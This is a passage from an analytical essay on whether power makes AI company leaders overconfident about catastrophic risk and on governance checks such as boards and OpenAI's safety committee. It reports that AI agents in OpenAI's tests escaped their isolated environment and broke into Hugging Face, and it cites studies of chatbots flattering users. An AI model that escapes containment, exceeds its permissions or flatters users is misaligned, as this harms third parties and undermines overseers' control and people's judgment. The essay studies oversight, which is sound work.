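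*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who received flattering responses were more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more trusting of the model.

An AI's confident tone may have a similar effect even without flattery. In a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence that an AI system expressed, and it stayed high after the AI was no longer involved. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not remove it. The paper also cites Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck, who found that just knowing that advice comes from an AI can lead people to rely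 on it too heavily in risky decisions, even when it conflicts with their own interests.

None of these experiments tested leaders. It isn't clear how they fit with the research on power, because people who feel powerful give human advice too little weight, while people in general may give AI advice too much. Suppose the dam's director asks a chatbot whether 1 in 1,000 is a sensible estimate for the spillway, and it tells her that her reasoning is excellent. She keeps the same estimate but is now surer of it, so an engineer who puts the risk at 1 in 100 will find it harder to persuade her. The heads of AI companies know that models flatter users, which might protect them, but the people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased.

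### What the leaders said before and after

If power makes leaders more optimistic, their stated estimates of the chance of catastrophe should fall as their power grows. Several AI leaders talked publicly about the danger before they ran AI companies, so we can test this roughly by comparing their earlier and later statements.

| Leader | Before leading a major AI company | While leading one |
|---|---|---|
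| Altman | 2015: superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | July 2026: the odds are "very low". September 2026: loss of control is possible |
| Amodei | 2013: debated the danger. 2017: feared an arms race | 2023: 10–25%. 2025: 25%. 2026: calls for a slowdown |
| Hassabis | No statement known from before 2010 | 2024: above zero. October 2026: recent AI hacks are "early warning shots" |
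| Musk | 2014: AI may be humanity's "biggest existential threat" | Estimates of 10–20%. September 2026: calls for a slowdown |

Altman's statements fit the prediction best. The warning in the table comes from his 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. In June of that year, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he told an audience that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" (Galef, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, 2015). By October 2025 he was calling the chance of disaster big enough to take seriously. When a reporter pressed him for a percentage in July 2026, he said the odds were "very low" and declined to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

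The change may be smaller than it sounds. The "greatest threat" can still be unlikely. In the same post, Altman wrote that an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He followed his 2015 remark about the end of the world with a promise of great companies in the meantime, which suggests he was half joking.

Altman's tone changed again about six weeks after the July interview. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports that he considered no gamble with humanity acceptable and would defy his investors if he had to pause development. Two days later he named two ways AI could go very badly: humans could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could gain enormous power (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). Altman had about as much power in September as in July,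 so something else must have changed his tone, most likely Coxon's resignation and the public alarm that followed.

Amodei's statements go against the prediction that power lowers leaders' estimates of risk. In 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. Two years later, when his company was much larger, he told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is the top of his earlier range.

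Musk already ran Tesla and SpaceX when he gave his warnings, so his case compares a powerful man with a more powerful one. He tweeted in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*, and *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) reported a similar warning that October. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and xAI in 2023. His later risk estimates of 10 to 20% are not obviously more hopeful. Fortune (2026) described him in August as consistently painting a utopian picture of AI and reported his prediction that money won't matter by 2036, but a month later he joined the calls for a slowdown. A person can expect AI to bring great wealth and still see a real chance that it causes extinction.

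The test barely works for Hassabis, because he has led DeepMind since he co-founded it. His concern shows no sign of having faded in that time. In 2025 he said that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it becomes a race (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). In September 2026 he backed Amodei's proposal to slow down, saying that the details needed work but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). A month later he said that current systems were not powerful enough to cause major damage, but that bigger incidents could arrive within a year or two (The News International, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026).

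President Trump held office throughout the autumn of 2026, so there is no earlier period to compare, but his public position still changed. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed robust regulation. Only the "hoax" remark is clearly a judgment of how likely disaster is, since the others concern policy, which he could change without changing his view of the risk.

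### The warnings came before the companies

Many critics think the companies' warnings are a sales technique. Alexander lists three versions of this charge: talk of danger makes the product sound powerful, it distracts from present harms, and it persuades governments to shut out smaller competitors. He replies that the leaders issued the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a recorded debate about superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he hoped to get AI organisations to cooperate, because he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety.

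Amodei's two early statements are good evidence that he did not invent the danger to sell Anthropic's products. They are weaker evidence about whether power changed him, because neither includes a probability to compare with his later ones. They also support selection, since he was worried before he sought control of an AI company.

A leader can also become more optimistic relative to other people without changing his estimate of the risk. AI systems have become far more capable since 2014, which has given people without power reason to revise their estimates too. Suppose outside experts raise their estimate from 5% to 15% while a company head stays at 10%. He was twice as worried as they were and is now less worried. For comparison, researchers would need to follow people who gave early warnings and never ran a company.

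The available comparisons are cruder. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, has estimated the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Amodei's and Musk's figures are similar, while Altman's "very low" is probably lower.

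Even a perfect record of these numbers would be a poor test of a leader's confidence in himself, because they can depend more on his company's chance of leading the field. Suppose a chief executive puts that chance at one in three. He thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if his company leads and 25% if a rival does, so his overall estimate is 20%. If power convinces him that his own company is much safer, and he cuts the 10% to 4%, his overall estimate falls only to 18%. If his view of every company's safety stays the same but his company's chance of leading rises to two in three, the overall estimate falls to 15%. Interviewers would learn more by asking each leader how likely a catastrophe is if his own company wins.

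### Public words and private beliefs

Leaders choose their words for investors, regulators, staff and courts. A chief executive has reason to sound reassuring before a share sale and worried when recruiting researchers who are worried about AI. Because these incentives can push statements about risk in either direction, we can't correct a statement by subtracting a known bias. A chart by Simon Fraser University, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, marks the leaders of AI companies as having a conflict of interest, with a note that this refers to their professional constraints and is not an accusation of dishonesty.

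The numbers also measure different things. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. Some estimates assume that somebody builds superintelligence, and others don't. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that a single figure doesn't show whether the speaker thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe or thinks it could but won't. Answers without a figure, such as "very low" or the "It's not zero" that Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind gave Fortune, could mean one chance in a million or one in thirty.

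Reports of what leaders plan in private are better evidence of what they believe. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an Axios report that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. If the report is right, these executives are not privately sure that all will be well. But their preparations don't show what they think about extinction, and many organisations rehearse events they consider unlikely.

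When an interviewer raised the strain of leading OpenAI amid fears about safety, Altman answered, "You get used to anything", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). People can get used to a danger without lowering their estimate of it, as smokers do. If this has happened to people who run AI companies, we could not tell from the risk estimates they state.

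### Critics of the leaders' judgment

Journalists and scholars have described these men as hubristic or as prophets, as in the title of the New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*. In *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026), Liz Bucar calls technology leaders' beliefs about the future an "eschatology", a doctrine about humanity's final destiny, and argues that it shapes how they develop AI behind closed doors. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), Natasha Lennard complains of "millenarian narratives" that let executives avoid dealing with the damage their products already do.

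Other critics accuse them of failing to understand the public. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, thinks that executives treat public anger as a presentation problem. This complaint concerns perspective-taking, which laboratory evidence links only weakly to power. Kayyem (2026), who writes about security, takes the leaders' warnings literally and argues that Altman, Musk and Amodei may be criminals because, by their own account, they are endangering everyone's lives.

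The critics disagree about risk. Kayyem thinks the danger is real and the leaders are reckless, whereas Lennard thinks talk of extinction serves the leaders' interests whether or not they believe it. The charge of messianism is that a leader exaggerates his own role in events, and he could do this while overestimating the danger. These critics also rely on speeches and interviews, so the objections to diagnosing a leader from a distance apply to them.

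VandeHei reports that Amodei used to give new employees a history of the atomic bomb and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped start the American bomb project and later tried to restrain the bomb's use. He thinks Amodei believes he is building the bomb and must finish before reckless people do. VandeHei also reports that Altman has an unshakable belief in scaling, the idea that larger models keep getting better, and that many former colleagues complain that Altman tells different people different things. Much of this comes from Roose's book and interviews, and former colleagues who fell out with a leader are not neutral witnesses.

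The strongest evidence of overconfidence may be the leaders' opinion of one another. Cowen, an economist who has read Roose's book, says in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026) that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the world would be best off if his own company won. At least two of them must be wrong, an error that Moore and Healy call overplacement. Their distrust of each other may still be justified, because all three could be unfit.

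Power probably did not cause Amodei's version of this belief, because he formed his low opinion of his rivals when he had too little power to get his way. Alexander traces it to Amodei's time at OpenAI, where he led a faction that put safety first and usually lost to one led by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as an adviser on ethics, proposed a coalition of AI companies to prevent an arms race, and recalls that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would win.

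### Rival explanations

Selection could explain much of this. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025), which had people lead teams of humans and of AI agents, found that overconfident people were more willing to lead. The correlation was 0.27 for human teams and 0.29 for AI teams, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. People who judged their own performance accurately added more to their teams, so the volunteers were not always the best choice. Research described in Macquarie University's *Why some of the most successful startup founders are ‘a bit toxic’* (2026) suggests that narcissism and manipulativeness may help people build start-ups and also break them. AI companies may also select for founders who believe AI will transform the world, since people who doubt this are unlikely to start one.

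Money offers a simpler explanation than power. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, argues that companies use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Cowen thinks this is too cynical about the leaders, who are already rich. Lennard notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings, which fits poorly with the theory that fear is good marketing, although a company might accept a brief fall in exchange for favourable rules. Money could also have the opposite effect, making a leader slow to notice dangers that would delay a profitable product. Someone with the same shares but little power would face the same temptation.

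The leaders may know more than outsiders because they see test results and unreleased models. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If learning about safety makes people worry, the leaders' high estimates may reflect good information. But people who are already worried also read more about safety, so we can't tell from the survey which came first. Private information could also lower a leader's estimate, and Altman's "very low" could come from reassuring evidence that only OpenAI has.

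The leaders themselves cite competition to explain why they keep building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. Umoh points out that the limits Amodei proposed in September depend on the whole industry, not on Anthropic alone. A leader might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and think that stopping his own company would reduce it only to 19%, because rivals would carry on. He could then keep building without misjudging the danger.

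But "it would happen without me" is also a judgment about risk, and a convenient one. A leader who overrates his own company's safety will underestimate how much good it would do to stop, and may even conclude that stopping would make things worse. The dam's director might likewise tell herself that a less careful firm would build the dam if she resigned. Once rivals agree to slow down, a leader who was driven by competition should be relieved and slow down with them, while one who trusts his own judgment too much will look for reasons why the limits should apply only to others.

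## Tests of institutional checks on leaders

Leaders who trust their own judgment too much are unlikely to correct it alone, so any correction has to come from other people or from rules. AI companies have their own checks on leaders, but researchers have mostly tested these kinds of checks on volunteers in experiments, officials and the heads of ordinary companies.

### Having to justify a decision

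Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that having to explain a decision to others can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the circumstances. People are most likely to question their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. That person should also be well informed, want an accurate answer, care how they reached their opinion, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

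Suppose the dam's director knows that her board wants to avoid an expensive closure. She can satisfy the board most easily by saying that the dam is safe. Tetlock (1985), in *Accountability*, described how people who can predict what their audience wants tend to give an answer that will please that audience. If she has already said in public that the spillway will hold, she will respond to a demand for reasons by looking for arguments that support what she said.

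Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested accountability on the staff of several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Having to justify themselves could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. This is a problem for checks on chief executives, who usually know what their shareholders want.

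The most relevant experiments combine accountability with power. *Masters of the universe* (Pitesa and Thau, 2013) reports three studies of investment decisions made with other people's money under moral hazard, where the person taking the risk doesn't bear the full cost if it goes wrong. Power made people more likely to choose what suited themselves, but only without the right kind of accountability. When they had to answer for how they reached a decision, they made fewer selfish choices and power did less harm. This fits Anderson and Galinsky's finding that power had less effect on people who felt responsible.

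Pitesa and Thau distinguish this procedural accountability from outcome accountability, in which people answer only for results. The difference matters for rare disasters. Suppose the engineer is right that the spillway has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, and that 100 directors of similar dams all ignore such a warning. After ten years, about 90 would have had no failure. A board that looked only at results would reward those 90 for the same mistake it punished in the other ten. If it instead asked each director how she had dealt with the engineer's warning, it could find all 100 mistakes before any dam failed.

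But Pitesa and Thau measured how selfishly people acted, not how accurately they judged. A director who sincerely believes the dam is safe has no selfish choice to give up, and she may describe a careful procedure that led her to the wrong answer. People can also come to treat procedures as paperwork. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter on how organisations should evaluate their staff, describes the benefits of judging people on their procedures and the gaps in the research supporting this approach.

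Accountability also needs someone with the power to impose it. Tobore (2023), in *On power and its corrupting effects*, points out that people low in a hierarchy can usually get a leader's misconduct corrected only through a third party, such as a court or the press. The third party may not exist, or may be biased or hard to reach. Each higher authority takes fewer cases, and nobody can correct the mistakes of the last one. An engineer whom the director overrules could go to the board, then to a regulator, and then to a court, which is more options than an adviser has when a president overrules them.

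This argument is about how institutions are built, so it doesn't depend on Tobore's account of the psychology, which is less reliable. For example, he cites the claim that powerful postures increase people's tolerance for risk, but Ranehill and colleagues could not reproduce that effect.

### Boards and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

After fraud brought down the energy company Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It required listed companies to have an audit committee of only independent directors, and it made executives certify their financial reports. At about the same time, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq changed their rules to require that most directors be independent. *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015) uses these changes to test whether tighter oversight restrains overconfident chief executives.

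They compared how much overconfident executives changed after 2002 with how much other executives changed. These invented figures for yearly investment, as a share of a company's assets, show why the second group is necessary:

| | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident executives | 9% | 6% | −3 points |
| Other executives | 6% | 5% | −1 point |

The better estimate of the law's effect is a two-point fall in investment. This is the three-point fall in the first row minus the one-point fall among executives who had little overconfidence to restrain. That one-point fall may have happened because the economy had slowed.

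The 2014 version of the study, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, used about 22,000 yearly records from 1992 to 2012 and measured executives' confidence by the valuable stock options they had kept. Before the law, confident executives spent more on buildings and equipment than others in their industry. After the law, this link was about 74% weaker, or 63% weaker when comparing each company with itself over time. Companies with confident executives also took less risk and paid larger dividends. Their profits, market value and long-run acquisition results improved, but investors' immediate reactions to the acquisitions did not clearly change.

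The main difficulty is that the technology boom had just ended. The executives with very valuable options had them because their companies' shares had risen a lot, and many of these companies had good reason to cut back when the boom collapsed. Comparing these executives with others doesn't solve this, because the collapse probably hit the two groups differently. The Enron scandal may also have made executives more cautious, whatever the law required.

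Banerjee and colleagues' best evidence that the end of the boom doesn't fully explain the change comes from companies that already had independent boards or audit committees from 1998 to 2001. The law required little change from these companies, and their overconfident executives' behaviour hardly changed on most measures. If the end of the boom were the full explanation, these executives should have cut back too. However, the researchers could check compliance for only about 7,500 of the records, and an effect is harder to detect in a smaller sample. Company-specific risk also fell in the companies that already complied.

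The improvement in profits is the least convincing result. *Can Reaching Corporate Income Goals Result in CEO Overconfidence?* (Johnstone, 2015) describes Johnstone's research with two colleagues on how executives make reported profits look better. After 2002, overconfident executives were more likely than others to do this through accounting adjustments. They also cut easily postponed spending, which raises that year's profit. Banerjee and colleagues had counted lower spending on sales and administration as a sign of restraint, but such cuts could reflect either better judgment or a wish to impress investors.

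### Strong boards and acquisitions

Kolasinski and Li (2011), in *Can strong boards and trading experience help CEOs make better decisions?*, tested boards more directly. They classified a chief executive as overconfident if she bought her company's shares within the next two years and the shares then did worse than those of similar-sized companies. They defined a strong board as one with 4 to 12 members, most of them outsiders. Their board data covered about 15,000 yearly records of large American companies.

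Having an overconfident chief executive multiplied a company's odds of making an acquisition in a given year by 1.5 without a strong board and by 1.11 with one. An overconfident executive would therefore raise a 10% chance of an acquisition to about 14% without a strong board and 11% with one. For acquisitions in a different line of business, the multiples were 2.24 and 1.49. The evidence that strong boards reduced the effect of overconfidence was borderline for acquisitions overall, since a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty, but it was somewhat stronger for acquisitions in other industries.

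Strong boards did not noticeably restrain executives whose share purchases later made money. Kolasinski and Li take this to mean that boards can tell justified confidence from overconfidence. An outsider majority had no clear effect by itself, and it seems the board also had to be small enough to act. Strong boards reduced the number of bad deals but did not improve the deals that overconfident executives still made. In the published version (2013), Kolasinski and Li again conclude that strong and independent boards help overconfident executives.

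A company that chooses a strong board may also be more careful in other ways. Kolasinski and Li adjusted for the company's complexity, past profits, the executive's power and several other features, and the result barely changed. Their measure of overconfidence is weaker, because a chief executive might buy shares for good reasons and lose money through bad luck, or because an acquisition she had just made turned out badly.

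They also found that in the years after overconfident executives lost money on their own shares, their acquisitions were on average no worse than other executives', and they bought fewer companies in other industries. This suggests that people can learn from losses that are prompt and personal. The dam's director may never have such a loss to learn from, because most risky decisions about the spillway will appear to have worked.

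Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, found that overconfident executives were more likely to face shareholder class actions and seemed to moderate their behaviour afterwards. But these suits come after the harm, and they protect investors rather than others affected by the company's decisions.

Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance*, modelled boards that want to maximise the company's value. In their model, such boards are more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one, and dismiss her only if her overconfidence is excessive. Consistent with this, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014), in *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, found that overconfident senior executives were more likely to become chief executive, and that mature, low-risk companies tended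 to appoint them and benefited from doing so. A board can therefore serve shareholders well and still choose a leader who is too optimistic about harm to everyone else. All these studies of boards judge decisions by spending, profits or share prices, so none shows that a board would stop a project that would mainly harm people unconnected to the company.

### Disagreement before the discussion

A board or committee can use its members' knowledge well only if they share it. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each person received some facts that everyone had and some that nobody else had. No one's facts alone identified the best candidate, but the three sets together did. The researchers formed some groups from people who initially preferred the same candidate and others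 from people who disagreed.

| The group before its discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one person preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped groups even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed chose a candidate without mentioning any facts. Having a single dissenter helped about as much as having three different opinions in the group. The researchers did not assign people to the kinds of group entirely at random, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

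These groups had no boss, and the researchers had told them that there was a right answer and that their facts differed. The dam's director and her staff are less equal, and nobody has told them either of those things. If she gives her opinion first, she may also remove disagreement that would have helped. Suppose she privately puts the yearly chance of a spillway failure at 0.1%, and four of her staff put it at 0.5%, 1%, 1% and 2%. The middle estimate of the five is 1%. If she speaks first and the other four each move halfway toward her estimate, the middle estimate falls to 0.55% and the highest to 1.05%. She would then hear lower estimates and more agreement, although nobody had learned anything about the dam.

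Collecting written estimates before the meeting would prevent this. The experiment supports the practice only indirectly, since it did not compare groups that wrote down their estimates with groups that didn't. It also suggests that the director should ask for the facts behind each estimate, because averaging the estimates would not reveal them.

Some organisations try to create disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured plan regardless of his own view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether this works as well as real dissent. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low award and saw that two others did too. In some groups, a third person argued for a high award, either because he believed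 in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in participants' responses had to come from whether they thought he meant it.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate and found that the sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of them. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

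A devil's advocate can still be better than no dissent. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which the technique improved group decisions. And Nemeth measured the quantity and quality of people's thinking, which may not produce a better final choice. But a board that has the option would do better to hear from the engineer who believes the spillway is unsafe than to ask a colleague to argue his position. That requires keeping such engineers on staff and letting them speak without risking their jobs.

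### Training in probability judgment

Friedman's two-minute written warning to military officers and officials is probably the simplest check that has been well tested. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the group that did not read the warning scored 0.041 worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The group that read it scored 0.024 worse, which is about 41% less of a shortfall. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from less extreme answers, so the warning made officials more cautious without teaching them more about the world.

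Other researchers have tested longer training. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast world events, randomly assigned some of them to an hour of online training. The trained group forecast better than the others, and some kinds of training had lasting effects. Megan Kelly and David Mandel found that six instructional videos made intelligence analysts more accurate. Friedman would rather give people repeated tests with feedback, and he found that surveying a class and sending each person an individual score took about 20 minutes of work.

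This is harder to apply to rare disasters. Friedman advises officials to treat an estimate of 90% as closer to 60%, and an estimate of 10% as closer to 40%. The advice fits his survey, in which statements that officials rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. It does not work for dams, because nobody should raise a well-founded estimate of 1 in 1,000 to almost 40%. The director would learn more by forecasting events that happen often enough to score, such as how many spillway gates will jam this year or whether a repair will finish on time. If her forecasts are consistently too optimistic, her board has a reason to doubt her estimate of the disaster too.

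### Term limits and toe-holders

Owen's account of hubris syndrome suggests term limits as another check. If power changes leaders over several years, a limit could remove them before the change goes far. There appears to be no direct test of whether term limits improve leaders' judgment of risk, and Owen's own cases are not encouraging. He told The Conversation that people who worked with Thatcher and Blair noticed a change in personality after several years in power, but he dates Blair's change to 1999, two years after Blair became prime minister. An American-style limit of eight years would have removed Blair in 2005, two years after the invasion of Iraq. George W. Bush ordered the same invasion in his first term.

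Term limits can also weaken accountability, because a leader who can't run again has less to fear from voters. Many governments already forecast tax revenue every year, so researchers could use those records to check whether forecasts become more optimistic the longer a leader stays in office, and whether they become more accurate when a term limit forces a change of leader.

The other check is what Owen calls a toe-holder, a person who works closely with the leader and holds her back, as if by the toe. He credits the term to Louis Howe, the adviser whose death he thinks contributed to Roosevelt's failed plan for the Supreme Court. Owen says that his own toe-holders are his wife and his assistant of 30 years, who tell him when he behaves badly.

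Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt that a frank adviser can restrain a powerful leader. In See and colleagues' experiment, people who felt powerful moved only about a fifth of the way toward a stranger's correct answer. A trusted friend may have more influence than a stranger, but nobody has measured how much more. Researchers could compare leaders whose closest adviser died suddenly with similar leaders whose adviser lived, since a sudden death is unlikely to depend on how hubristic the leader has become. Without such a comparison, they can't rule out that leaders who keep frank advisers were already willing to listen.

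### Evidence and authority

The checks below are in order of how strong the evidence is that they improve decisions. The order of the third and fourth is debatable, because the accountability experiments randomly assigned people to conditions, while the board studies observed real chief executives.

| Check | Best evidence | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Training in probability | Randomised test on serving officials, scored against facts | Regular feedback on events that happen often |
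| Real disagreement | Experiment on 135 small groups with a known right answer, not fully randomised | People with different information who can speak safely |
| Having to justify the procedure | Three experiments on power and other people's money | Informed judges who ask before the leader commits herself |
| Strong board | Records of real chief executives, not randomised | An outside majority that can refuse a plan |
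| Lawsuits | Companies' behaviour after being sued | Victims who can sue, and a leader who survives to learn |
| Toe-holder | Biographies and Owen's own experience | Frankness, and a leader who listens |
| Term limit | No direct test | A rule that the leader can't change, and a good successor |

The checks near the top are the easiest to test, but they also depend most on the leader's cooperation. Training can't stop a director who ignores it, whereas a board can refuse to sign the contract. An effective check on a determined leader would need four things:

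- It needs information that the leader doesn't control. A board that hears about the spillway only from the director will learn what she already believes.
- The people who apply it need independence. They shouldn't owe her their jobs or share in the profit from keeping the dam open.
- They need authority to delay or stop the decision, because a leader can listen politely and carry on.
- They need to act before she has committed herself, while a change of mind costs her little and the harm is still avoidable.

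Leaders may resist the third condition most. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why boards need to take action on power-hungry leaders* reports that leaders who hold on to decision-making rights are willing to give up some of their organisation's expected earnings to keep control. It also describes collapsed companies where whistleblowers saw the problem early but their superiors ignored or overruled them. A leader who would give up earnings to keep control is unlikely to create a strong check on herself, and may weaken one she has the power to change.

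## Checks on AI company heads and officials in 2026

Boards, trustees, regulators and judges can restrain the people who direct frontier AI, but few of them get the facts in time, are independent of the leader and also have the power to stop a decision. OpenAI's directors had enough independence and legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was reinstated within five days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

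OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a for-profit company. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. The six directors were Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair), Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI's chief scientist), and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over until Sunday night, when the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch. Hours later, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman.

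On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Of the four, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him on the board.

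The board was independent enough to dismiss Altman, but it may have been badly informed. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. Taylor replied that a law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause it. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

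The board had formal authority but little practical power, because the directors controlled few things that the staff valued. A planned sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion depended on the company staying together, and Microsoft could offer everyone another job.

The directors might have done better if they had first explained their decision and won over senior staff and Microsoft. The staff may have been right to want Altman back, so his return is not evidence that his judgment was poor. But any board that wants to dismiss the head of an AI company now knows that most of the staff might leave too.

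### OpenAI's safety committee

Altman rejoined OpenAI's board in March 2024. Two months later the company set up a safety and security committee with him as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, became its chair.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) adds three protections:

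- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it gives up its right to appoint directors, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

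The notice requirement matters because a leader could otherwise weaken the committee quietly.

The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally asked OpenAI to delay two models, and that nobody had pushed back. Its independence is less certain. Altman sits on the foundation's board, and nine of that board's 11 members also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano was appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline in the agreement, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

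It is also unclear how much the committee knows. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reconstructed the sequence. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

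There is no public record of whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its members work part-time, and the coalition found no sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The committee has a right to approve company actions on "safety and security", but OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words. The dangerous decisions in this case concerned tests of unreleased models. If the committee mostly reviews finished models, its review will often come too late to stop a dangerous test.

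### Anthropic's trust and founders

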